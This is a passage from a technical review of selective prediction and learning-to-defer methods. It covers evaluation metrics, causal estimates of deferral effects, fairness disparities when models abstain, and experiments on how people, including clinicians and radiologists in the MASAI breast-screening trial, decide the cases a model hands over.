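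Later researchers have used AUGRC with some reservations. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) points out that two confidence scores from the same classifier have the same *a*, so AUGRC must rank them as AUROC does and can't serve as an independent check on the comparison. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (2025) considered AUGRC but kept AURC because it focuses on performance at low coverage, where AUGRC gives errors less weight. The two metrics ranked methods similarly in that paper, with a correlation of 0.91 between AUGRC and the excess of AURC over its best possible value. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) reports both AURC and AUGRC.

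We find Traub and colleagues' argument convincing for method development, when nobody knows yet which coverage a user will want. A clinic that knows what coverage it wants can skip both averages and look at the errors at that coverage.

### What an area leaves out

A method can have a good area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) and still be a poor choice at the coverage a clinic needs. The method in *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026), for example, does best at coverages of 50% to 70% but falls behind at 80%. *ShiftGuard* (2026) therefore reports selective risk at coverages of 50%, 70%, 80% and 90% alongside AURC.

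Areas that only count errors also ignore how bad each error is. Suppose two models make mistakes at the same ranks, but one misses melanomas and the other raises false alarms. Their AURCs are identical, although with the losses used earlier the first model does ten times as much harm. *UtilityBench* (2026) proves that this problem is general and that AURC can even rate the more harmful of two systems as strictly better. AUGRC has the same weakness when it counts errors equally, but Traub and colleagues designed it to work with other losses, so a clinic could give missed melanomas more weight.

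Plain counts may be more useful to the people who run a clinic. *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026) reports the share of would-be errors that go to review (caught errors), the share of all cases that the system clears wrongly (escaped errors), and a rate of wasted reviews. At a threshold of 0.80, the melanoma model sends 85 of its 120 errors (71%) to the dermatologist. The other 35, or 3.5% of all images, escape review. The dermatologist also reads 215 images that the model would have labelled correctly.

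### What a deferral system has to beat

When a model can defer, the relevant accuracy is that of the human and model together. Researchers plot it against coverage because one system can usually run at many thresholds. In *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026) consider it desirable for a clinic to be able to change how much the system defers without fully retraining it.

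One end of the curve shows how the model performs alone, and the other shows how the person performs alone. The two achieve synergy only if the curve rises above both ends somewhere in between. *Who Should Predict?* (2023) plotted such curves for several methods on datasets with real people's answers, and the person and model together were often more accurate than either alone.

Beating the model isn't enough to show that the deferral rule works. If the person is better than the model, handing over cases by lottery also raises accuracy. At coverage *c*, with model accuracy *A_M* and human accuracy *A_H*, random deferral gives an expected accuracy of

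$$A_{\text{random}} = c\,A_M + (1-c)\,A_H$$

which is a straight line between the two ends. The next table applies this to the running example, with 300 of 1,000 images going to the dermatologist.

| | Errors | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 120 | 88.0% |
| Dermatologist alone | 110 | 89.0% |
| 300 random images deferred | 117 | 88.3% |
| 300 least confident deferred, dermatologist gets 60 wrong | 95 | 90.5% |
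| 300 least confident deferred, dermatologist gets 90 wrong | 125 | 87.5% |

In the last row, the confidence threshold does worse than a lottery, because it picks out the images that the dermatologist also finds hard.

This can happen with real systems too. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) calculated what would happen if a small language model passed its least confident answers to a larger one, Gemma 4 31B. The small model was right 92.7% of the time and Gemma 87.5%. With 10% of the answers deferred, the pair would be right 93.4% of the time, compared with 92.2% for random deferral by the formula above. With 50% deferred, accuracy would fall to 87.7%, below the 90.1% expected from random deferral. Perfect routing would have reached 95.7%, so the pair missed most of the possible gain. The paper has no confidence interval for the small gain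 at 10%, so it doesn't claim that the gain is real. The expert here was another model, and a person may find different questions hard.

Every accuracy figure should be reported with coverage, because a deferral system can score well without a useful classifier. In tests by Montreuil and colleagues on CIFAR-10 photographs, a system trained with the 2025 loss by Mao, Mohri and Zhong deferred every image, so all of its accuracy came from the experts. Its classifier was right at most 11.6% of the time, little better than guessing among ten classes. Montreuil and colleagues' own system answered about half of the images itself and was more accurate.

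When a system defers often, it is also essential to compare it with the person alone. In a house-price experiment in *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025), the system deferred 91% of cases with one expert and 99% with three. It beat both the expert alone and random deferral at the same rate.

*Learning to Defer with Scoring Functions* (Ponomarev, 2026) proposes a single number to measure deferral performance across all coverages, along with its best possible value. Like AURC, this measure is more useful for comparing methods than for choosing a threshold. All these comparisons assume that people answer deferred cases as they would without a model.

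### The causal effect of deferring

The accuracy of a team of a person and a model combines the cases that the system deferred with those it didn't. Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues (2025), in *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems*, separate them by treating deferral like a medical treatment. Each case has two possible outcomes, one if the model answers and one if the person does, and the effect of deferral is the difference between them.

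If the model's predictions are available even for deferred cases, this effect can be read off case by case. It is +1 if the person is right and the model would have been wrong, −1 if the reverse is true, and 0 if both are right or both are wrong. With *n_d* deferred cases, the average effect is

$$\hat\tau = \frac{1}{n_d}\sum_{i\,\text{deferred}} \Big(\mathbb{1}[h_i = y_i] - \mathbb{1}[f_i = y_i]\Big)$$

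where *h_i* is the person's answer, *f_i* the model's and *y_i* the truth. In the running example, the dermatologist is right on 240 of the 300 deferred images and the model would have been right on 215. The average effect is 25/300, or 8.3 percentage points. The team's accuracy rises by only 2.5 points over the model's, since the other 700 images are unaffected.

Palomba and colleagues criticise earlier work for reporting only the team's accuracy, but they also prove that the gain in team accuracy equals the average effect of deferral multiplied by the share of deferred cases (8.3 × 0.3 = 2.5). Anyone who knows the coverage can therefore convert one into the other. The case-by-case effects are more valuable because they show which groups of people benefit.

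One test used tweets with hate-speech labels. When the best system deferred about 10% of the tweets, human answers were 29.5 percentage points more accurate on those tweets than the model's would have been. When it deferred every tweet, the difference was only 1.9 points, so the system was good at finding the tweets where people did better. These figures may overstate the human advantage because, according to *Who Should Predict?*, the "right" label in this dataset is a consensus of annotators, and the human answer comes from one of them.

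### When the model's answers are missing

Sometimes nobody can see what the model would have said about the deferred cases. A company may refuse to give those predictions to an auditor, for example. Palomba and colleagues then use *regression discontinuity*, a method from economics that compares cases just on either side of a cutoff. Let *K* be the score that determines deferral, with higher values favouring the person, and let *κ* be the threshold. If *T* is 1 when the team's answer is right and 0 when it is wrong, the effect at the threshold is

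$$\tau_{\text{RD}} = \lim_{k \downarrow \kappa} E[T \mid K=k] \;-\; \lim_{k \uparrow \kappa} E[T \mid K=k]$$

Suppose the model is right on 80% of the images that the system only just keeps, and the dermatologist is right on 86% of those it only just defers. The two groups of images are nearly alike, so deferring such images seems to raise accuracy on them by 6 percentage points.

This requires a continuity assumption: the accuracy that the model would have and the accuracy that the person would have must both change smoothly with the score around the threshold. The assumption would fail if, for example, staff adjusted the scores of patients they were worried about to get them over the threshold. It can never be proved from data, though data can sometimes show that it is false. The framework also assumes that deferring one case doesn't affect the result of another, which is doubtful if dermatologists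 get tired as they review more deferred cases.

A clinic can use the sign of the jump to decide which way to move the threshold. If the jump is positive, the person is better than the model on borderline cases, so the system should defer more. In Palomba and colleagues' synthetic data, the jump was −35.6 points at 20% coverage and +48.5 points at 60%. It was close to zero between 40% and 50%, where the team was most accurate.

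On real data, the method often detected no effect, partly because few cases lie close to any threshold. One exception was a system tested on the tweets at 90% coverage, where deferral raised accuracy at the threshold by 34.8 points (*p* = 0.00004). Even a clear result like this applies only near the threshold, so it doesn't show whether people help with the cases the model is least sure about.

### Averages that hide harm

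As a model abstains more, it can make fewer errors on average even though one group of people gets no benefit. The invented figures below split the 1,000 images by skin tone and keep the usual totals.

| | Images | Errors if the model answers all | Images answered at 0.80 | Errors among those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lighter skin | 900 | 90 (10%) | 650 (72%) | 20 (3%) |
| Darker skin | 100 | 30 (30%) | 50 (50%) | 15 (30%) |
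| **All** | **1,000** | **120 (12%)** | **700 (70%)** | **35 (5%)** |

Abstention cuts the overall error rate from 12% to 5%. The error rate for patients with darker skin stays at 30%, and more of them have to wait for a dermatologist.

Erik Jones and colleagues found this pattern in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*. They tested five datasets of photographs, X-rays and text in which a misleading cue usually accompanies the right answer. In the X-ray dataset, patients with fluid around the lungs often have a chest tube as treatment. A model may learn to rely on the tube and then miss the fluid in patients who don't have one. These patients most need a diagnosis, since they may not have been treated yet.

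On all five datasets, average accuracy rose as the model abstained more. On a task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, abstaining on half the examples raised accuracy from 65% to 75% for the worst-off group and from 77% to 95% for the next worst, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20. On a task of identifying hair colour in photographs of faces, the worst-off group's accuracy fell.

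Jones and colleagues explain the fall with the *margin*, which is the model's confidence when it is right and the negative of its confidence when it is wrong. Suppose the margins in one group follow a bell curve with a mean of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 1. The model is right about 31% of the time. If it answers only when its confidence is above 1, it is right on 18% of the cases it answers, because the threshold removes a larger share of the right answers than of the wrong ones. They prove that when margins follow a bell curve, abstaining always raises accuracy on the answered cases for a group that starts above 50% and always lowers it for a group that starts below.

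A group that starts above 50% can still fall further behind other groups. To test for this, they compared each model with a reference that gives the same number of right and wrong answers but spreads them without regard to group. In the table above, such a reference would have an error rate of about 14% for patients with darker skin, compared with the actual 30%. The real models also did substantially worse than their references for the worst-off group.

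### Unequal coverage

Groups may also differ in how often the model abstains. *The Margin Knows the Background* (2026) proves that groups have equal coverage at every threshold only if the confidence score is statistically independent of group. A clinic might find one threshold that gives groups equal coverage, but their accuracy could still differ.

Unequal coverage isn't always unfair. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) examined models that predict how pupils will answer mathematics questions and abstain on about 20% of cases. Abstention rates were 19% to 22% for each gender, but rose from 15–18% for younger pupils to 22–29% for older ones. The paper attributes this rise to harder questions for older pupils rather than to unfairness. That explanation seems reasonable, although abstention rates alone don't show whether the remaining predictions were equally accurate for all groups.

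Deferral can concentrate on one class as well. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) trained three systems to detect a collapsed lung on chest X-rays. Only 3.2% of the training images were in the rarer class. With a target of deferring 10% of all images, the systems deferred 38% to 48% of those in the rarer class. A hospital may want this if its radiologists are good at these cases.

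Whether more deferral helps a group therefore depends on the people who take the cases. Palomba and colleagues used the same collection of chest X-rays to study a different condition, airspace opacity (cloudy areas in the lung). At 80% coverage, deferral raised accuracy on the deferred images by 26.2 points for men. For women, the effects were smaller and not statistically significant at any coverage. Their conclusion that deferral benefits men but not women is too strong, because an effect can miss significance when a group is small, and they report no test of the difference between men and women.

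### Remedies

Jones and colleagues had the most success when they made the classifier fairer before it abstained. They trained it with group DRO, which minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst. Abstention then improved accuracy for the worst-off group on all five datasets, about as fast as in the group-blind reference, though small gaps remained on two. The method requires knowing each person's group during training.

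Other researchers change the rule for abstaining. *Selective Regression Under Fairness Criteria* (2021) studies models that predict numbers instead of labels, and requires every group's error to fall as coverage falls. It proves that this happens if the model's features capture everything about group membership that is relevant to the outcome and the model abstains where the outcome varies most. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) drops confidence scores because they make models abstain more on small subgroups. Its method abstains only when the data contain enough evidence to rule out both possible labels for a subgroup.

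For deferral, a fairness constraint can count the person's errors as well as the model's. *Who Should Predict?* requires the team's overall error rate to be the same for two groups. This targets what patients experience, but finding the exact solution takes too long on large datasets. Such a constraint could also be met by making the better-served group worse off. Madras and colleagues added a fairness penalty to the training loss, but according to *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), their approach needs each patient's group label when the system is in use. That paper proposes a method that doesn't need the label, and notes that existing fairness benchmarks for medical imaging don't cover deferral.

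Without a benchmark, a clinic can still report coverage, selective risk and the dermatologists' accuracy separately for each group. Doing so will require many more images from small groups than reporting an overall figure would. In the example, with 15 errors on 50 answered images, the 95% interval for the error rate is about 19% to 44%.

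## How people decide the cases a model hands over

Most evaluations of deferral use answers that people gave with no model involved. Researchers collect a person's answer to every case, work out which cases the system would have deferred, and count how many of those the person got right. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) note in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* that such simulations assume people who know a model has abstained will decide as they would with no AI in their workflow.

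The system's advantage depends heavily on how accurately people decide the deferred cases. In the running example, the dermatologist mislabels 60 of the 300 deferred images, and the whole system makes 95 errors. If working with the system lowered the dermatologist's accuracy on those images from 80% to 75%, the dermatologist would mislabel 75 of them and the total would rise to 110 errors, the same as for the dermatologist alone.

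In the system loss, the dermatologist's answer is *h(x, z)*, which depends only on the image *x* and on what the dermatologist knows about the patient, *z*. A more realistic version would be *h(x, z, m, S)*, where *m* is whatever the screen shows about the model's predictions and its decision to defer, and *S* is the set of other cases the dermatologist has been reading. Using *h(x, z)* assumes that neither *m* nor *S* affects the answer. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) describes the body of research on how users respond to abstention as small, but four experiments test parts of this assumption.

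### Telling people that the model deferred

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) varied the message in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*. Their model judged whether photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. About seven in ten of these photographs are empty because heat or wind set off the camera. The system deferred the roughly 1% of images whose scores fell in a range where the model was less likely than a person to be right. The researchers estimated that this would cut the human work from 302 hours a month to about 3.

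In the experiment, 198 people recruited online each labelled 80 deferred images. The researchers chose the images so that the model was right on exactly half. For 20 images, participants saw only the image. For the other 60, they also saw that the model had deferred, what it had predicted, or both. The table shows how often participants were right. The two approximate figures follow from averages that Bondi and colleagues published.

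| | Prediction hidden | Prediction shown |
|---|---|---|
| Deferral not mentioned | 58.4% | about 56.5% |
| Deferral mentioned | 61.9% | about 59% |

A simulation would have assumed that people score 58.4%, as they did without any message. Telling them about the deferral raised their score by 3.5 percentage points (*p* < 0.001), so the simulation would have underestimated it.

Bondi and colleagues suspect that participants took the notice as a sign that an image was difficult and concentrated harder, though they didn't record how long participants took. Every participant saw images with and without the notice, so participants may have shifted some of their effort from the unmarked images to the marked ones. In a system that shows people only deferred cases, the notice would apply to every case, and the gain might be smaller.

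Showing people the model's prediction lowered their accuracy because wrong predictions changed more answers than right ones did. Without the deferral notice, a right prediction raised accuracy by 5.1 points and a wrong one lowered it by 8.7. People who saw no messages already agreed with the model on 70% of the images it got right but 45% of those it got wrong, so a wrong prediction could change more answers.

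If these effects stayed the same, showing the prediction would help only if the model were right on more than 8.7 / (8.7 + 5.1) = 63% of the deferred images. The model was right on 58% of them, so hiding the prediction was better. Hiding it might not be better for images that a system defers because the expert is excellent, such as those on which the model is right 85% of the time and the dermatologist 95%.

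Bondi and colleagues don't expect the results to hold for every dataset or level of expertise. They also tested two people who work with the Serengeti images. Both did better when they knew the model had deferred, but their results for the four messages otherwise differed somewhat from those of the other participants.

### Deferring what people are good at

The people in the Serengeti experiment scored only a little above the 50% they would have got by guessing on the deferred images. A system that learns what people are good at can hand over cases that people find easier. Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues (2023) tested one in *Human-AI Collaboration*, using distorted photographs of 16 kinds of object, such as bears and boats. The system deferred a photograph when its estimate of a person's chance of being right, learned from past answers, was higher than the model's confidence.

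The researchers randomly assigned 196 people to three groups, and each person labelled 20 photographs.

| Group | Photographs | Accuracy | Satisfaction (1 to 5) | Confidence in own ability (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Told about the deferral | Deferred | 84.5% | 3.65 | 5.29 |
| Not told | Deferred | 83.7% | 3.62 | 5.37 |
| Working alone | Random | 67.1% | 3.35 | 4.63 |

Only the first two groups test the assumption, because they labelled the same kind of photographs. Their accuracy differed by 0.8 points, a difference that could easily arise by chance (*p* = 0.93). But with about 65 people in each group, the 95% interval for the difference runs from roughly −3 to +5 points, so the result is compatible with no effect and also with a gain as large as the one in the Serengeti experiment.

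The 17-point gap between people who labelled deferred photographs and those working alone comes mainly from the choice of photographs. The model would have been right on only 60% of the deferred ones. People and model together were right 80.0% of the time, compared with 75.8% for the model alone. These figures imply that the system deferred about 17% of the photographs, so the synergy required only a modest amount of human work.

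People who labelled deferred photographs were also more satisfied with the task and more confident in their ability. Hemmer and colleagues conclude that the extra confidence explains part of the gain in accuracy. We doubt this, because they measured confidence after the 20 photographs. People may have felt more confident because they had just labelled photographs they found easy. A system that defers whenever the model is unsure could instead discourage people by giving them hard cases all day.

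### Clinicians who see only some of the predictions

Many medical models predict several things about the same patient, so they can withhold one prediction and show the others. Jabbour and colleagues, some of whom ran the 2023 *JAMA* experiment on biased predictions, studied how clinicians react when a model does this. Their figures below come from the paper's August 2026 revision.

In the study, 259 clinicians from hospitals in nine US states decided how to treat patients described in written case histories. As in the 2023 experiment, the patients had acute respiratory failure, which could come from any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, or from none of them. For each disease, the clinician decided whether to give the standard treatment (antibiotics, diuretics or steroids), and the model gave a separate prediction.

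Each of the 259 clinicians treated three patients without AI and then six with it. One group of 125 saw all the model's predictions. The other 134 saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of some predictions. They first had to tick a box confirming that they understood the message, including that the model "may or may not believe" the patient had the disease.

The researchers chose which predictions to hide using an oracle, a method that relies on the true diagnoses. The oracle hid every wrong prediction and enough right ones to make up about 11% of those hidden. The table covers only decisions where the oracle would hide the prediction, so the model was usually wrong.

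| | No AI | Predictions shown | Model abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Missed treatments, among patients who needed them | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Needless treatments, among patients who did not | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Accuracy was 62% without AI, 50% when people saw the model's wrong predictions, and 55% when the model abstained and those predictions were hidden. Researchers running a simulation would assume that abstaining restores the full 62%. The 7-point shortfall is not statistically significant, and Jabbour and colleagues report no test of the 5-point improvement over showing the predictions, so the types of error provide the clearest evidence against that assumption. When the model abstained, needless treatments returned to their original level, but missed treatments stayed 11 points higher than without AI (*p* < 0.05).

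Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may take an abstention as a sign that the disease is absent. Clinicians may also focus on the diseases with a visible prediction. For example, if the screen shows that pneumonia is likely and the model abstains on heart failure, a clinician may treat the pneumonia without checking for heart failure. The Serengeti experiment couldn't have revealed this problem, because each image came with only one question.

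All the clinicians treated the patients without AI first, and no group worked without AI throughout, so fatigue or loss of interest may have contributed to the rise in missed treatments. That rise was about the same whether or not the model abstained. The clinicians rated the cases as slightly harder when the model abstained, but there is no sign that this made them more careful, as a hint of difficulty may have done in the Serengeti experiment.

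Missed treatments rose by 13 points among the 181 clinicians who had never used a decision support tool at work, but by only 2 points among the 78 who had. Training might therefore help, but the researchers didn't test this difference for statistical significance, and the experienced clinicians were also older and more often physicians.

These results still favour abstention over showing wrong predictions, because abstaining greatly reduced needless treatments while missed treatments stayed about the same. A real system would help less than the oracle, because it would show some wrong predictions and hide more right ones. Designers could try hiding all of a patient's predictions whenever the model abstains on one. Clinicians would then have no single missing prediction to interpret, but they would lose useful predictions about the other diseases.

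A system can help without an oracle. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment by Noti and Chen in which people estimated defendants' risk before trial. People gave their own estimate first, and the system showed them a risk score only if it predicted that the score would be more accurate than theirs. Their final predictions were better than when they always saw the score. Here, people who take a missing score as support for their own estimate are usually right. But because the comparison was with always showing the score, we can't tell whether people behaved as they would have without AI.

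### Lopsided sets of deferred cases

Deferral changes the mix of cases people see, so they may not decide as they would without AI, even when every prediction is hidden. Pesenti and colleagues' systems deferred a disproportionate share of collapsed lungs. The researchers deliberately produced the same kind of imbalance in a model that classifies galaxies as smooth or non-smooth, by removing some images of one class from the training data. That class's share of the deferred images rose from about half to about 90% with two of the three deferral methods, and to 67% with the third.

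They then asked 226 people recruited online to classify 150 deferred galaxies each. One group saw equal numbers of the two classes, another saw 90% smooth galaxies, and the third saw 10%. Nobody learned the true mix or whether their answers were right. The table shows their accuracy, including two approximate figures derived from the published averages.

| Galaxies shown | Accuracy on smooth | Accuracy on non-smooth | Accuracy on all |
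|---|---|---|---|
| 90% smooth | 62% | 86% | 65% |
| 50% smooth | 72% | about 78% | 75% |
| 10% smooth | 79% | about 65% | 66% |

People in both lopsided groups did worse on the class that made up 90% of their images, so their overall accuracy fell by about 10 points.

People told the two classes apart about equally well in all three groups. With both classes weighted equally, average accuracy was 74%, 75% and 72%. But how often people used each label changed. The group with 90% smooth galaxies called about 57% of its images smooth, and the group with 10% called about 39% smooth. In both groups, the answers were much closer to an even split than the images were.

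### Two explanations

One of the two psychological explanations Pesenti and colleagues considered is the *prevalence effect*, people's tendency to miss things they rarely come across. Researchers have found it in laboratory searches, airport security and breast screening, usually when the target appears in no more than 10% of the images. The effect would lower accuracy on the rare class, but accuracy there was no lower than in the balanced group, so it can't explain the result.

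The *test-taker's effect* comes from research on multiple-choice exams. Students who have answered "C" four times in a row may doubt that the next answer is also "C", even if it looks right. People who expect about as many smooth galaxies as non-smooth ones may likewise start to change correct answers. This would lead to more errors on the common class, and people did make more errors there.

Pesenti and colleagues also looked at the moments when participants switched from one label to the other. In the lopsided groups, a switch was less likely to be right after a longer run of identical answers. Each extra answer in the run lowered the odds of a correct switch by about 8% in one group and 5% in the other. The balanced group showed no such decline.

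This is weaker evidence for the test-taker's effect than it seems. In the group with 90% smooth galaxies, a "smooth" answer was right about 98% of the time and a "non-smooth" answer only about 20%. Long runs were mostly runs of "smooth", so a switch after one was usually to "non-smooth" and usually wrong. The same pattern could therefore appear even if people ignored their earlier answers. People may also have judged each galaxy against the ones before it, so that a fairly smooth galaxy looked less smooth after many very smooth ones. Pesenti and colleagues don't consider their evidence for the effect conclusive.

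The prevalence effect may still matter in hospitals, where radiologists search for a specific abnormality and know that it is rare. Deferral could reduce the effect for a radiologist who reads only the deferred images, because the abnormality could be more common among them. If new chest X-rays had the same mix of classes as the training images, collapsed lungs would make up about 12% to 16% of the images deferred at 90% coverage, compared with 3.2% of all images.

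Pesenti and colleagues suggest warning people that the deferred cases may be unevenly distributed, but they did not test this. If the test-taker's effect is the cause, a warning should help, because people would no longer expect an even split.

### Routing in breast cancer screening

A large Swedish trial of breast screening deliberately gave radiologists this kind of information. The trial, MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), ran at four screening sites from April 2021 to December 2022. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to either screening with AI or the usual double reading by two radiologists.

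In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, a commercial system called Transpara gave each mammogram in the AI group a cancer risk score from 1 to 10. The score determined how many radiologists read the mammogram.

| Risk score | Radiologists | What they saw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | One | The score |
| 8 or 9 | One | The score, then marks on suspicious areas |
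| 10 | Two | The score, then marks on suspicious areas |

The radiologists first read each mammogram without the marks, then turned the marks on. For the roughly 1% of mammograms with the highest risk, they were told to recall the woman for more tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the workload and the cancers found. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the final results. *Interval cancers are* cancers that screening did not find and that were detected before the next screening or within two years of the last scheduled one.

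| | With AI | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Screening with AI needed 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost no additional false alarms. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which was 12% lower with AI (95% confidence interval, 35% lower to 18% higher). The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%, so the trial met its goal, but it did not prove that AI reduces interval cancers.

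The gain in sensitivity (*p* = 0.031) may not mean that women benefited. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but the rates imply only about 11 fewer interval cancers. The researchers assigned women at random, so the two groups should have started with similar numbers of cancers. Chance aside, most of the extra cancers would therefore have been found without AI only after the follow-up period, or never. Finding them raises sensitivity in both cases, but it benefits women only if early treatment helps them.

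The types of cancer found are fairly reassuring. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive, and both groups had the same number of the lowest-grade ductal cancers that had not yet spread into surrounding tissue. Results from the next round of screening should show how many of the extra cancers AI had simply found earlier.

### How MASAI differs from abstention

In MASAI, at least one radiologist read every mammogram, so the model never decided a case alone and its coverage, as the term is used for abstention, was zero. Radiologists had less reading to do because the mammograms of about 93% of women were read once instead of twice.

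The score also differs from a confidence score, because it indicates how likely cancer is rather than how likely the model is to be right. A scan with an obvious tumour would score 10 and be read by two radiologists, although an abstaining model might be confident enough to label it without a radiologist.

The MASAI researchers also wanted the scores to influence the radiologists, an effect Hernström and colleagues call a "beneficial bias". Knowing that cancer was rare among low-scoring mammograms and common among high-scoring ones was supposed to help radiologists raise fewer false alarms in the first group and miss fewer cancers in the second. The radiologists did not just follow the scores. They recalled only 39% of the women in the highest-risk 1%, despite the instruction to recall all but obvious false alarms.

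The trial can't show how much this influence helped, because the AI group received the scores, the marks and the new reading procedure together. The marks alone may have led radiologists to many of the extra cancers. The results also come from 16 radiologists at one reading centre, most of them very experienced, who used one AI system and one make of mammography machine.

Still, MASAI measured what radiologists did when they knew the model's scores, whereas the retrospective test of CoDoC on English mammograms assumed that people ignore the AI. MASAI cut the number of readings per woman from about 2.1 to 1.2, compared with 0.7 in the CoDoC test. To go below one reading per woman, a screening programme would have to let the model clear some mammograms without a radiologist seeing them, which MASAI did not test.
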